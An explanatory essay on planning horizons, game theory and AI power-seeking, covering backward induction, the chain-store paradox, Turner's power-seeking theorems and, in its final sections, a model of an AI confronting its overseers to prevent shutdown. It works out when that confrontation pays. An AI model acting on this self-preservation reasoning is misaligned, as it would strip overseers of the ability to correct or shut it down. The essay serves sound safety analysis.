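# Does finite-horizon planning make powerful agents dangerous to others?

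## What a finite horizon is, and what makes an agent dangerous

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Its planning horizon is how far into the future it looks when it chooses. A finite horizon is a limit on how far ahead its plans or concerns reach. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog. A dog will turn and run for a reward it expects soon, but it plausibly does not act for goals a few months away, whereas people will work now for a holiday next year.

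Whether such a limit makes a strong agent dangerous to weaker ones is disputed, because a longer future gives an agent more reason both to cooperate and to seize control. An agent that will never meet its neighbours again has no later trade to lose and no reprisal to fear if it cheats them. An agent with a long future risks losing trade and facing reprisals, but it can also use whatever it seizes for longer, so control over its neighbours' land, or over the people who could switch it off, is worth more to it. Some of the disagreement also arises because the phrase "finite horizon" covers four different situations.

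### Four things called a finite horizon

An agent is hired to run a joinery workshop. A sawmill next door sells it timber, a smith sells it hinges, and honest trade with the sawmill earns the agent 3 units of profit a day. The four cases below all involve the number ten, but how much the sawmill is worth to the agent on the tenth day depends on the case.

In the simplest case, the agent has a fixed deadline. The job ends on the tenth evening, everybody knows it, and nothing that happens afterwards counts for the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a finite horizon this way, as the agent not caring what happens after a given step. The trade with the sawmill is worth 30 units to the agent on the first morning, but only that day's 3 units on the tenth. The date is therefore part of the agent's situation, just as its stock is, and Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic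 Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that policies for such problems often change with time.

Suppose instead that the workshop stays open permanently and the agent plans only for the next ten days each morning. This is a receding horizon, because the end moves forward each day. On day ten, the agent plans up to day nineteen. It always has ten days ahead of it, so the sawmill is worth 30 units every morning. Engineers use this method to control chemical plants, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes it as a safety feature for AI. It argues that overseers can more easily predict what a short-sighted planner will do, and that designers can more easily write a reward function that is safe enough for it.

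The end may also be soft. The owner sets no date, but the agent gives each day's profit only nine tenths of the weight it gives the previous day's. Or the agent weighs all days equally, but each evening there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner closes the workshop. The continuation probability, the chance that the dealings go on for another round, is then 0.9. Under either arrangement, no day is ever known to be the last, and the trade is worth 30 units on the first morning and on every later morning the workshop opens.

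Finally, the horizon may end when the agent reaches its goal. If the owner wants ten tables and the agent makes one a day, the agent is finished once the tenth stands in the owner's house. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this an indefinite horizon: the agent looks ahead a finite number of stages without knowing the number beforehand, and does not consider what it will do after reaching its goal. If the smith delivers the hinges late, the work may take twelve days instead of ten. Because the number of steps can vary, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, a problem of this type does not in general reduce to one with a fixed deadline, unless someone can put an upper limit on that number. The sawmill loses its value to the agent when the last plank arrives, whatever the date, and the agent can bring that day nearer by working faster.

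The receding horizon limits how far ahead the agent calculates, while a deadline, a discount or a finished goal limits what it can gain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the problems of reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward, into those with a fixed number of steps, those that stop at a terminal state, endless ones with discounted rewards, and endless ones scored by their long-run average reward. A receding horizon is not on that list because it is a way of computing an answer and leaves open what the agent is scored on. The average-reward agent differs most from all the workshop agents, because no finite stretch of days, however profitable, changes its long-run average.

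### Discounting and the chance of an ending

The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. An agent that expects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the whole stream at

r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + d³·r₃ + …

If every reward is the same size r, the sum is r/(1−d). Trade that yields 3 units a day is worth 30 units to an agent with d = 0.9 and 300 units to one with d = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−d) is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for the first agent and 100 for the second.

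*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers this as a rule of thumb, and it is only approximate. The share of the total value that lies beyond step n is dⁿ, so an agent with d = 0.9 still has about 35% of the total beyond its tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total. Covering all but 1% takes 44 steps at d = 0.9 and 459 at d = 0.99. A discounting agent also gives some weight to every future reward, however distant. At d = 0.9, a reward fifty days away keeps half a percent of its weight, so a prize worth 194 days' profit would count for as much as one day's profit now. An agent with a fixed deadline on day ten would give that prize no weight.

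The horizon also depends on the length of a step. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred days for an agent that decides once a day, but less than two minutes for one that decides every second. Designers of AI systems often choose the discount factor for practical reasons unrelated to how the system treats others. For example, Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found evidence that a shorter horizon can help an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

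A chance of ending has the same effect as impatience. If the workshop survives each evening with probability p, the chance that it is still open k days from now is pᵏ. The agent's expected profit from that day is pᵏ·r, and its expected total is r + p·r + p²·r + …, or r/(1−p). This is the formula for discounting, with p in place of d. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and conclude that, on this reading, problems researchers call infinite are certain to end, but at an unknown time. The equality holds on average, so any one workshop may close on the first evening or run for fifty days.

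If an agent discounts future rewards and might also be shut down at each step, its effective discount factor is its original discount factor multiplied by the probability that it is not shut down at that step. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of being shut down by its human overseers at each step. Its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which shortens its horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

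Two agents with the same effective horizon may have different reasons to interfere with the people around them, because a discount factor can express either a preference for early rewards or an outside risk of termination. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) separates these two meanings and warns that a single constant may describe the risk wrongly when the ending depends on what the agent does. An agent whose future is short because the owner of the workshop may close it can lengthen that future by changing the locks, while an agent that is only impatient cannot lengthen its future by acting against the owner. In Saklakov's example, an AI that removes the 1% risk doubles its horizon.

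### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

A single day's trade between the workshop and the sawmill can be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose they exchange sealed crates, and each can cooperate by packing what it promised or defect by packing rubbish. The first number in each cell is the workshop's payoff, and the second is the sawmill's.

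| | Sawmill cooperates | Sawmill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Workshop defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the sawmill is honest, the workshop gets 5 by cheating and 3 by dealing fairly. If the sawmill cheats, the workshop gets 1 by cheating and 0 by dealing fairly. Cheating is better in both cases, so the workshop doesn't need to guess what the sawmill will do. The sawmill is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) names two motives for cheating. Greed is the extra gain from cheating an honest partner (5 − 3 = 2), and fear is the loss avoided by cheating a dishonest one (1 − 0 = 1).

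Letting the players move in turn does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes the philosopher David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no reason to return the favour. The second farmer foresees this and offers no help, so both lose their harvests. The argument requires only that each player prefers a higher payoff and that there is no later round in which cheating would lower a player's payoff, so it applies even without malice or superior strength.

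Later rounds change the calculation, because a cheated sawmill can refuse to deal tomorrow. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes repetition as perhaps the best-known way to get cooperation in this game, and adds that a lower discount factor sustains less of it. In laboratory experiments, people also cooperate much more when the game is likelier to continue, though mostly once they have experience with it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, in which a random draw decided whether each game continued. For one set of payoffs, it estimates that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among people playing their first such game, and from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth.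 However, these subjects were evenly matched, and the worst any of them could do was defect.

### Betrayal, destruction and power

Betrayal, as in the crate of rubbish, means taking more than one's share, and it leaves the victim able to respond. A destructive act permanently removes another agent's ability to act or its means of living, whether or not the act is hostile. The workshop commits one if it burns down the sawmill, or if it diverts the stream that drives the saw because it wants the water for its own lathe.

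Power-seeking is also a separate matter. It means acquiring resources, options or safety from shutdown because they help with almost any goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves conditions under which the best policies tend to seek power, but leaves open whether, when or why such policies disempower anyone else.

A powerful agent is one that can commit destructive acts against others with little loss to itself and without effective retaliation. Power in this sense is relative, so a workshop that is powerful against the sawmill may still be helpless against the police. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with an AI that is not yet powerful by this definition. It can buy or steal zinc that humans own. It prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to theft followed by sanctions such as fines or limits on its electricity,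 so it trades for as long as it expects the humans to carry out the sanctions. For a powerful agent, that worst outcome is not possible. Saklakov makes the same assumption in his model, where the AI's takeover always succeeds and the AI bears a single loss at the start.

Repetition therefore restrains a powerful agent less than it restrains an equal, because a powerful agent that cheats risks losing later trade but not being punished. It can also choose which round is the last, since destroying the victim ends all dealings with it, however far ahead the agent plans. Conitzer and Oesterheld list a related limit of repetition as a remedy, which is that a nuclear war is fought only once. If the workshop destroys the sawmill, it loses 3 units a day and gains whatever the mill's yard yields each day without the mill, so a longer horizon increases both the total loss and the total gain.

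Opinions differ on how that comparison usually comes out. One view is that a known end makes powerful agents dangerous, because an agent with no future trade to lose will betray others on the last day, and backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, then leads it to betray them on earlier days too. Saklakov and others argue that the danger comes from long horizons, because an agent that looks further ahead gains more from removing anyone who might stop it. Thompson argues that even a far stronger agent usually benefits from restraint, and that the worst outcome for humans requires three things at once: no credible sanctions, nowhere else to go, and an AI that cares little about the future.

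## The view that a known end makes agents dangerous

The argument for this view is that a known end spoils more than the last day of the workshop's ten-day contract. Because both sides can see that day coming, betrayal on it would spoil the earlier days too. Even Thompson treats an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future as the bleakest case.

### How betrayal spreads back from the last round

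Suppose the two firms trade for exactly n days, both know n, and each wants the highest total profit. Each day has the same payoffs as the single round described earlier. On day n they have no later trade to protect, so both cheat.

Now take any earlier day, with k days still to come, and suppose that both firms will cheat on all k of them whatever happens today. Mutual cheating pays each of them 1 a day, so each will earn k in total from those days. From today onward, the workshop's total is:

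| | Sawmill cooperates today | Sawmill defects today |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop cooperates today | 3 + k | 0 + k |
| Workshop defects today | 5 + k | 1 + k |

Every cell contains the same k, so cheating earns 2 more if the sawmill is honest today and 1 more if it cheats. The sawmill faces the same table, so both cheat. This means that if both firms are sure to cheat on the last k days, they also cheat on the day before. They are sure to cheat on the last day, so they cheat on the last two days, then the last three, and so on back to the first day. Game theorists call this unravelling, and it happens however large n is. Over ten days each firm earns 10, whereas honest trade would have earned each of them 30.

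Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the argument in *Games and Decisions* (1957) but did not expect people to follow it. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, credits them with the conjecture that reasonable people will cooperate if the game is repeated.

Game theorists usually state the result in terms of equilibrium. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is subgame perfect if this holds from every point the game could reach, including points the two strategies would never lead to. This stricter requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

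*Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmussen 2006) shows that allowing empty threats would not rescue cooperation either. Suppose that some Nash equilibrium led to cooperation on some days. After the last of those days, both firms cheat and earn 1 a day. A firm that cooperates on that last day could gain at least 1 immediately by cheating instead. If it then cheated on every later day, it would still earn at least 1 a day, however the other firm responded. The firm would be better off cheating, so the strategies were not in equilibrium.

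The economist Reinhard Selten applied the same reasoning in 1978 to a game in which one player is much bigger than the others. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes the game, in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war.

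| | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff in that town |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival opens, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival opens, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it would rather share the market for 2 than fight for 0. The rival knows this and opens. A price war in the nineteenth town cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. All 20 rivals open, and the chain earns 40. Intuitively, the chain should instead fight the first rival to frighten off the other nineteen, which would earn it 95 in total if it worked.

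A known end therefore undermines threats as well as promises. People who threaten reprisals to restrain a powerful agent face the same problem as the chain store if each reprisal would hurt them more than it immediately helped them. If the agent knows which reprisal would be the last, it has no reason to expect any of them.

### A strong agent and a partner it could destroy

A player cannot remove another in either of these games. The following example, with invented numbers, adds that possibility. The workshop is now a powerful agent. Each day it can either trade with the sawmill and earn 3, or seize the mill's timber and machinery for a one-time gain of 10. After a seizure the mill is gone, and the workshop earns nothing more from it.

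Suppose first that the sawmill is passive and stays where it is. If the workshop trades until day t and seizes on that day, it earns 3(t − 1) + 10. Each day of waiting adds 3, so the workshop seizes on the last day. Under a ten-day contract it earns 37, compared with 30 for never seizing and 10 for seizing on the first morning. Under a contract of 1,000 days it earns 3,007 instead of 3,000. A longer contract only postpones the seizure, and an observer could not use 999 days of honest trade to predict what the workshop will do on the thousandth.

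If the dealings have no last day, the result depends on the discount factor d. Permanent trade is worth 3/(1 − d) to the workshop and an immediate seizure is worth 10, so trade is worth at least as much when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 10, which means d ≥ 0.7.

Planning to seize later does not help, because the workshop faces the same comparison every day. With a discount factor d of 0.9, trade is worth 30 and the mill is safe. With d = 0.5, trade is worth only 6 and the workshop seizes the mill's property on the first morning. The more that property is worth, the higher d must be for the workshop to leave it alone. If it were worth 100, d would have to be at least 0.97.

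Suppose instead that the workshop does not discount, but its owner has a one-in-four chance of closing it each evening. Trade is then worth 3/0.25 = 12 on average, which is more than 10, so the workshop never seizes, even though trade lasts only four days on average. Under a fixed contract of 1,000 days, the same workshop destroys the mill. In this comparison, the danger comes from knowing which day is the last, not from having few days left.

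With a receding horizon, the workshop plans a seizure that it never carries out. If it looks ten days ahead each morning, its best plan is to trade for nine days and seize on the tenth. But it follows only the first day of that plan before it plans again, so the seizure is always nine days away. It would seize only if it looked a single day ahead, because it would then compare 10 from seizing with 3 from trading.

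### When the partner can leave

Now suppose the sawmill can respond by moving away before any day begins, after which neither firm earns anything from the other. The sawmill earns 2 a day from the trade and loses 10 if the workshop seizes its property. The contract runs for ten days, and both firms know it.

The sawmill expects a seizure on day ten, so it leaves the night before. That makes day nine the last day of trade. The workshop would earn 3 by trading on day nine and nothing afterwards, so it would rather take the 10. The sawmill foresees this too and leaves before day nine, which makes day eight the last, and so on. In the end, the sawmill leaves before the first day and trade never starts.

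Both firms lose by this. Ten days of honest trade would have earned the workshop 30 and the sawmill 20. Even if the sawmill had stayed until the workshop seized its property on day ten, it would have finished with 9 × 2 − 10 = 8, which is more than zero. Game theorists call this a commitment problem: a deal would leave both sides better off, but the sawmill cannot trust the workshop to keep it. The workshop would willingly promise on the first day not to seize the property, but keeping that promise on the last day would cost it 7.

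The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler game with the same difficulty. Two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack and keeping them, and the game stops as soon as anyone takes two. By backward induction, the first player takes two bills immediately and nobody gets the rest, even if the stack holds a hundred.

In the version where the sawmill can leave, it foresees the seizure and does so, which ends the two firms' trade but saves the mill. The workshop destroys the mill only if the mill cannot leave or does not foresee the seizure. A known end can therefore destroy weaker parties that are trapped or too trusting, and those that get away still lose the benefits of cooperation.

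### What an endless game permits

An endless prisoner's dilemma has no last round, so backward induction has no starting point. Suppose both firms follow what game theorists call the grim strategy, which is to deal honestly until somebody cheats and then to cheat forever. A firm that stays honest earns 3/(1 − d). A firm that cheats today earns 5 now and 1 on every later day, or 5 + d/(1 − d) in total. Honesty is at least as good when

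3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.5.

The threat is credible because, once each firm expects the other to cheat forever, cheating is its own best reply.

This threshold is lower than the 0.7 in the seizure example only because of the numbers chosen. If the mill's property were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold for leaving it alone would be 0.4. More importantly, the sawmill can retaliate after being cheated, because it stays in business, but not after being destroyed.

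The grim strategy is one of many ways to sustain cooperation in an endless game. Under the folk theorem, two players who are patient enough can sustain any pair of average payoffs that their choices can produce, provided each gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to. In the firms' game that minimum is 1 a day, because a firm can always secure 1 by cheating. The firms can therefore sustain honest trade at 3 each, or an arrangement in which the workshop averages over 4 while the sawmill gets barely more than 1. Rasmussen adds that the chance of the game ending in any round must be small. With three or more players, the others must also be able to punish a cheat without punishing themselves.

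The theorem shows only which outcomes are possible. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a firm that expects its partner to cheat every day does best by cheating every day. Rasmussen therefore considers it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in some equilibrium of an endless game. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that many people defect every time in laboratory games, even when the chance of another round is high enough to support cooperation.

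The folk theorem also applies only to games in which players face the same choices every round, and a destructive act breaks that condition. But the seizure example has a similar problem. Suppose the dealings have no end and the workshop is patient, with d = 0.9. If the workshop expects the sawmill to leave tomorrow, it will seize today. A sawmill that foresees this leaves immediately, which confirms the workshop's expectation. Without a known end, the two firms can trade peacefully forever or fail to trade at all.

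### What the argument assumes

The full argument, in which betrayal spreads from the last round to the first, has five premises:

- The players know when their dealings will end.
- The agent gains by betraying its partner in the last round.
- Rationality is common knowledge, which means that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.
- The agent gives no weight to the welfare of others.
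- Nobody can make a binding promise.

The premise that an agent gains by seizing in the last round is more likely to hold if the agent is powerful. On the last day, the workshop earns 7 more by seizing than by trading. If it were weak, a court could remove that gain with an expected fine of more than 7. A powerful agent by definition faces no effective retaliation, so it gains by seizing whenever the victim's property is worth more to it than one last day of trade. It has no such gain if the victim owns little that it wants.

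Power also makes it harder for an agent to make binding promises, because a court that cannot punish the agent cannot hold it to a contract. This hurts the powerful agent itself. A weaker workshop could sign an enforceable contract and earn 30 from ten days of trade, while the powerful one earns nothing because the sawmill leaves.

The claim that binding promises are impossible is open to dispute, particularly for agents that can inspect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the philosopher Peter Danielson on game-playing programs that can read each other's code before they move. Some cooperate with copies of themselves but defect against programs that always defect. The encyclopedia suggests that such transparent agents may do better if they can irrevocably fix their future conduct.

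However, Rasmussen shows that the order in which the players commit matters. If both firms in a ten-day prisoner's dilemma commit to a strategy at the same time, they still cheat every day. If the workshop commits first, it can choose the grim strategy, and the sawmill's best reply is then to trade honestly for nine days and cheat on the tenth. The workshop earns 27 and the sawmill 32, far more than the 10 each would earn if both cheated every day.

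The premise that the agent gives no weight to others' welfare is stronger than the argument needs. Thompson assumes it for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its designers intended. Suppose instead that the workshop counts each unit the sawmill gains or loses as a fraction w of a unit of its own. On the last day, seizing is worth 10 − 10w and trading is worth 3 + 2w, so the workshop seizes whenever w is below 7/12, or about 0.58. A workshop that cared half as much about the sawmill as about itself would still destroy it. Power does not directly affect this premise, because it changes what an agent can do rather than what it wants.

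The argument requires players to know more than that all dealings eventually end, though they need not know the exact date. Rasmussen distinguishes a game that will end at some uncertain time before a fixed date from one with a constant chance of ending. In the first, the maximum time remaining shrinks each day, so the game behaves like one with a known end.

Suppose the owner will close the workshop on one of ten evenings, all equally likely, and the sawmill is passive. Seizing immediately is worth 10. On day seven, the chance of another day is 3/4, so trading today and seizing tomorrow is worth 3 + 3/4 × 10 = 10.5, and the workshop trades. On day eight, the chance has fallen to 2/3 and the same plan is worth about 9.7, so the workshop seizes. If the sawmill can leave, it can do the same calculation and leave before day eight, and from there the trade unravels as before.

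Some philosophers conclude that cooperation could unravel in almost all dealings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gregory Kavka the argument that any commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for this to happen. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve a customer more than 10¹² times, so their dealings have such a limit. The encyclopedia objects that the players could work out when betrayal becomes advantageous only if they also knew in advance how likely the dealings were to continue after each round, and each would have to believe that the other had worked it out too.

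An agent powerful enough to prevent its own shutdown may no longer have the known end that this view assumes.

Betrayal on the last day does not depend on common knowledge of rationality, the most disputed premise. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that defecting in the last round is optimal whatever a player believes about its opponent. Seizing a passive sawmill does not depend on that premise either.

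Reasoning back one day from the last requires only some suspicion. The sawmill should leave before day ten if it thinks the chance of a seizure that day is more than one in six, because it would lose 10 in a seizure and earn only 2 from trade. If the workshop thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the sawmill will leave before day ten, it should seize on day nine. Here the imbalance of power strengthens the argument, because a partner with much to lose will leave on a slight suspicion. But carrying the reasoning back to the first day also requires each firm to have beliefs about the other's beliefs, and this chain grows longer with each earlier day.

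The proof also assumes that a firm would still expect cheating after a long run of honest trade. Ken Binmore argues that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction once somebody had departed from it. Robert Aumann, by contrast, formally defended the claim that common knowledge of rationality at the start is enough to keep them to it. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* tries to avoid the problem with a weaker assumption, that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. Experience seems to move people towards the theory, since Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players defect for more of a game of known length as they gain practice.

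## The view that long horizons are the danger

An agent with a short future has little time to use anything it seizes, though it also has little to lose by betraying its neighbours. If the workshop's owner may close it on any evening, an agent that expects to run it for one more day risks at most a day's profit, while an agent that hopes to run it for thirty years could lose nearly thirty years' profit. The far-sighted agent has much more reason to take the owner's keys, and more use for extra timber, money and machinery.

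This argument applies even to agents that do not value power for its own sake. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computing equipment. Other writers had already argued informally that capable agents would seek power as a means to other goals, but Turner and colleagues supplied the first formal theory.

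### Why most goals favour staying in operation

The theory concerns agents in a Markov decision process, which is a set of states the agent moves between. The action it chooses in each state determines the chances of reaching each state next. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent could collect from the next step onward, averaged over many possible reward functions.

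Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state it can never leave, the agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can settle permanently in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so it ranks low in power.

The discount factor determines how much the extra options matter, as an invented example shows. Tonight the workshop agent can either let the owner close the business for good or keep it open. If it keeps the workshop open, it spends tomorrow reorganising and then chooses one of nine permanent ways to run the place. Each of these eleven conditions, including closure, has its own random reward between 0 and 1. The day of reorganising is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the nine permanent arrangements is worth 0.9. A share 1 − d of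 the value of staying open comes from the first day and a share d from everything after it, so the chance that closure is the better choice is

1 − 0.5(1 − d) − 0.9d = 0.5 − 0.4d.

An agent with d = 0 considers only tomorrow's reward, so its goal favours closure half the time. This falls to 30% with d = 0.5 and about 10% with d = 0.99.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by swapping rewards between states. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set of options better, a swap turns it into one that makes the larger set better. So at least as many of the swapped versions of a reward function favour the larger set as the smaller one, which is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour the larger set.

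Some of their results hold for every discount factor, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. The result that covers the most environments assumes a discount factor of 1, which means the agent maximises its long-run average reward and only the condition it ends up in matters. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies stays in one state forever, while a survivor can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour survival. The earliest versions of the theorems applied only to agents that did not discount, according to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*.

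Real agents usually discount a little and rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues showed that power changes smoothly as d approaches 1, so an action that gains strictly more power at d = 1 still does when d is close enough to 1. They left open whether such an action is also optimal for most goals when d is slightly below 1. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later examined other kinds of agent, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn from their environment.

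These theorems support the claim that a patient agent tends to resist shutdown, but none of them shows that such an agent harms anyone, which would need a separate argument. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when d is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

### What counting goals can predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar result without a discount factor. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and cares only about how good that outcome is. It has more power when it can produce a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another offers and something more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every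 direction, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing capacity come close to having this effect.

Every tree of this kind ends, so a finite horizon does not by itself remove an agent's reason to gain power. A workshop agent with a fixed deadline thirty years away can still use the owner's keys until then. The deadline protects the owner only if too little time remains for the agent to take the keys and benefit from them.

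Tarsney also proves that for many pairs of positions, no ranking by power predicts which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

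The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Seeking such power would serve nearly any goal, unless the agent's prospects are already good or it would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world where even the strongest agents face many rivals, Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less. He too leaves open when an agent that seeks power also seeks to take it from others. Friends who order a pizza together can each have complete power over the toppings if they would all accept anyone's suggestion. When goals conflict and nobody defers, one agent's power at least partly limits another's.

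In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs far more than the theorems provide. The fact that power may help with many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that removing humans could narrow an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

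Thorstad's objection to the counting itself applies to the workshop example. Suppose a closed workshop contains ninety rooms, and the agent can move freely between them and count sheep in any of them forever. A fully patient agent now has ninety permanent conditions available after closure and nine in an open workshop, so closure becomes the best choice for about 91% of random reward functions. A defender could reply that the rooms are practically identical and a sensible agent would value them alike. But then the number of states is weak evidence of what agents want, and it is equally weak when shutdown counts as a single state.

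Thorstad adds that training does not assign goals at random. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that does not mean the person narrowly avoided becoming one. As evidence that language models understand human values, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research in order to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answer in conversation may differ from what it does when training rewards it for results.

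These objections weaken forecasts that treat an agent's goals as random. They are less effective against forecasts about an agent with a known goal that it can achieve only while running, such as a workshop agent rewarded for each day's profit.

### A model of confrontation

Saklakov models an agent of this type as an AI that receives a reward r at every step it keeps running and nothing after shutdown. At each step, its human overseers shut it down with probability p. The AI can instead confront them, which means permanently removing their ability to shut it down. A confrontation always succeeds, but it carries a one-time penalty of C and uses a step in which the AI receives no reward.

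If the AI complies forever, its expected total is r/(1 − d(1 − p)). If it confronts the overseers immediately, it gets −C + d·r/(1 − d). Its gain from confrontation is therefore

−C + d·r/(1 − d) − r/(1 − d(1 − p)),

where d is the discount factor, which Saklakov writes as γ. With r = 1, d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, compliance is worth about 50.3 and a free confrontation is worth 99. Confrontation pays if C is below about 48.7, so the AI would give up almost fifty steps of reward to remove a 1% risk.

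An agent with d = 0.5 never gains from confrontation. It values all the rewards after the present step, taken together, at exactly one step's reward, and it must give up one step's reward to confront anyone. Even if shutdown were otherwise certain, confrontation could at best gain the agent as much as it gave up.

If confrontation carries no penalty, the agent gains from it when d is greater than 1/(1 + √p), which is a simpler way to write Saklakov's formula. The effective horizon must then be longer than 1 + 1/√p steps. This threshold is 11 steps at a 1% risk of shutdown and 101 steps at a 0.01% risk.

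Saklakov's AI discounts the future and has no deadline. In a finite version, which is not in Saklakov's paper, the AI values all steps equally but stops for good after a fixed number of steps, n. With r = 1 and p = 0.01, compliance is worth (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 and confrontation is worth n − 1 − C. The table compares the two versions.

| How far ahead the AI cares | Highest cost at which confrontation pays, in steps of reward |
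|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5 | never pays |
| Discount factor 0.9 | never pays |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 48.7 |
| Fixed deadline after 10 steps | never pays |
| Fixed deadline after 15 steps | 0.006 |
| Fixed deadline after 30 steps | 3.0 |
| Fixed deadline after 100 steps | 35.6 |
| Fixed deadline after 1,000 steps | 899 |

Over ten steps, the risk of shutdown reduces the AI's reward by less than half a step's worth on average, so removing that risk is not worth the one step that a confrontation takes. Over 15 steps, a confrontation with no other downside is barely worthwhile. Over 100 steps, the same risk reduces the AI's reward by about 37 steps' worth. For short contracts, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the contract's length, because a longer contract has more chances of shutdown and each shutdown loses more reward.

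In both versions the AI confronts its overseers immediately or never, because each step of delay exposes it to another chance of shutdown. The workshop with a fixed contract waited until the last day to seize the sawmill's property. A receding horizon kept the workshop from ever seizing anything, because the seizure always came at the end of the plan. But a confrontation comes at the start of the plan, so an AI that always looks 100 steps ahead will carry it out.

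Patience has opposite effects in the two examples because the agents attack different things. The workshop destroys a source of its income if it seizes the sawmill's property, while Saklakov's AI protects its income by confronting its overseers, and both the loss and the gain grow with the agent's horizon. The same patient agent could therefore spare a sawmill that supplies it and still remove an owner who can shut the agent down.

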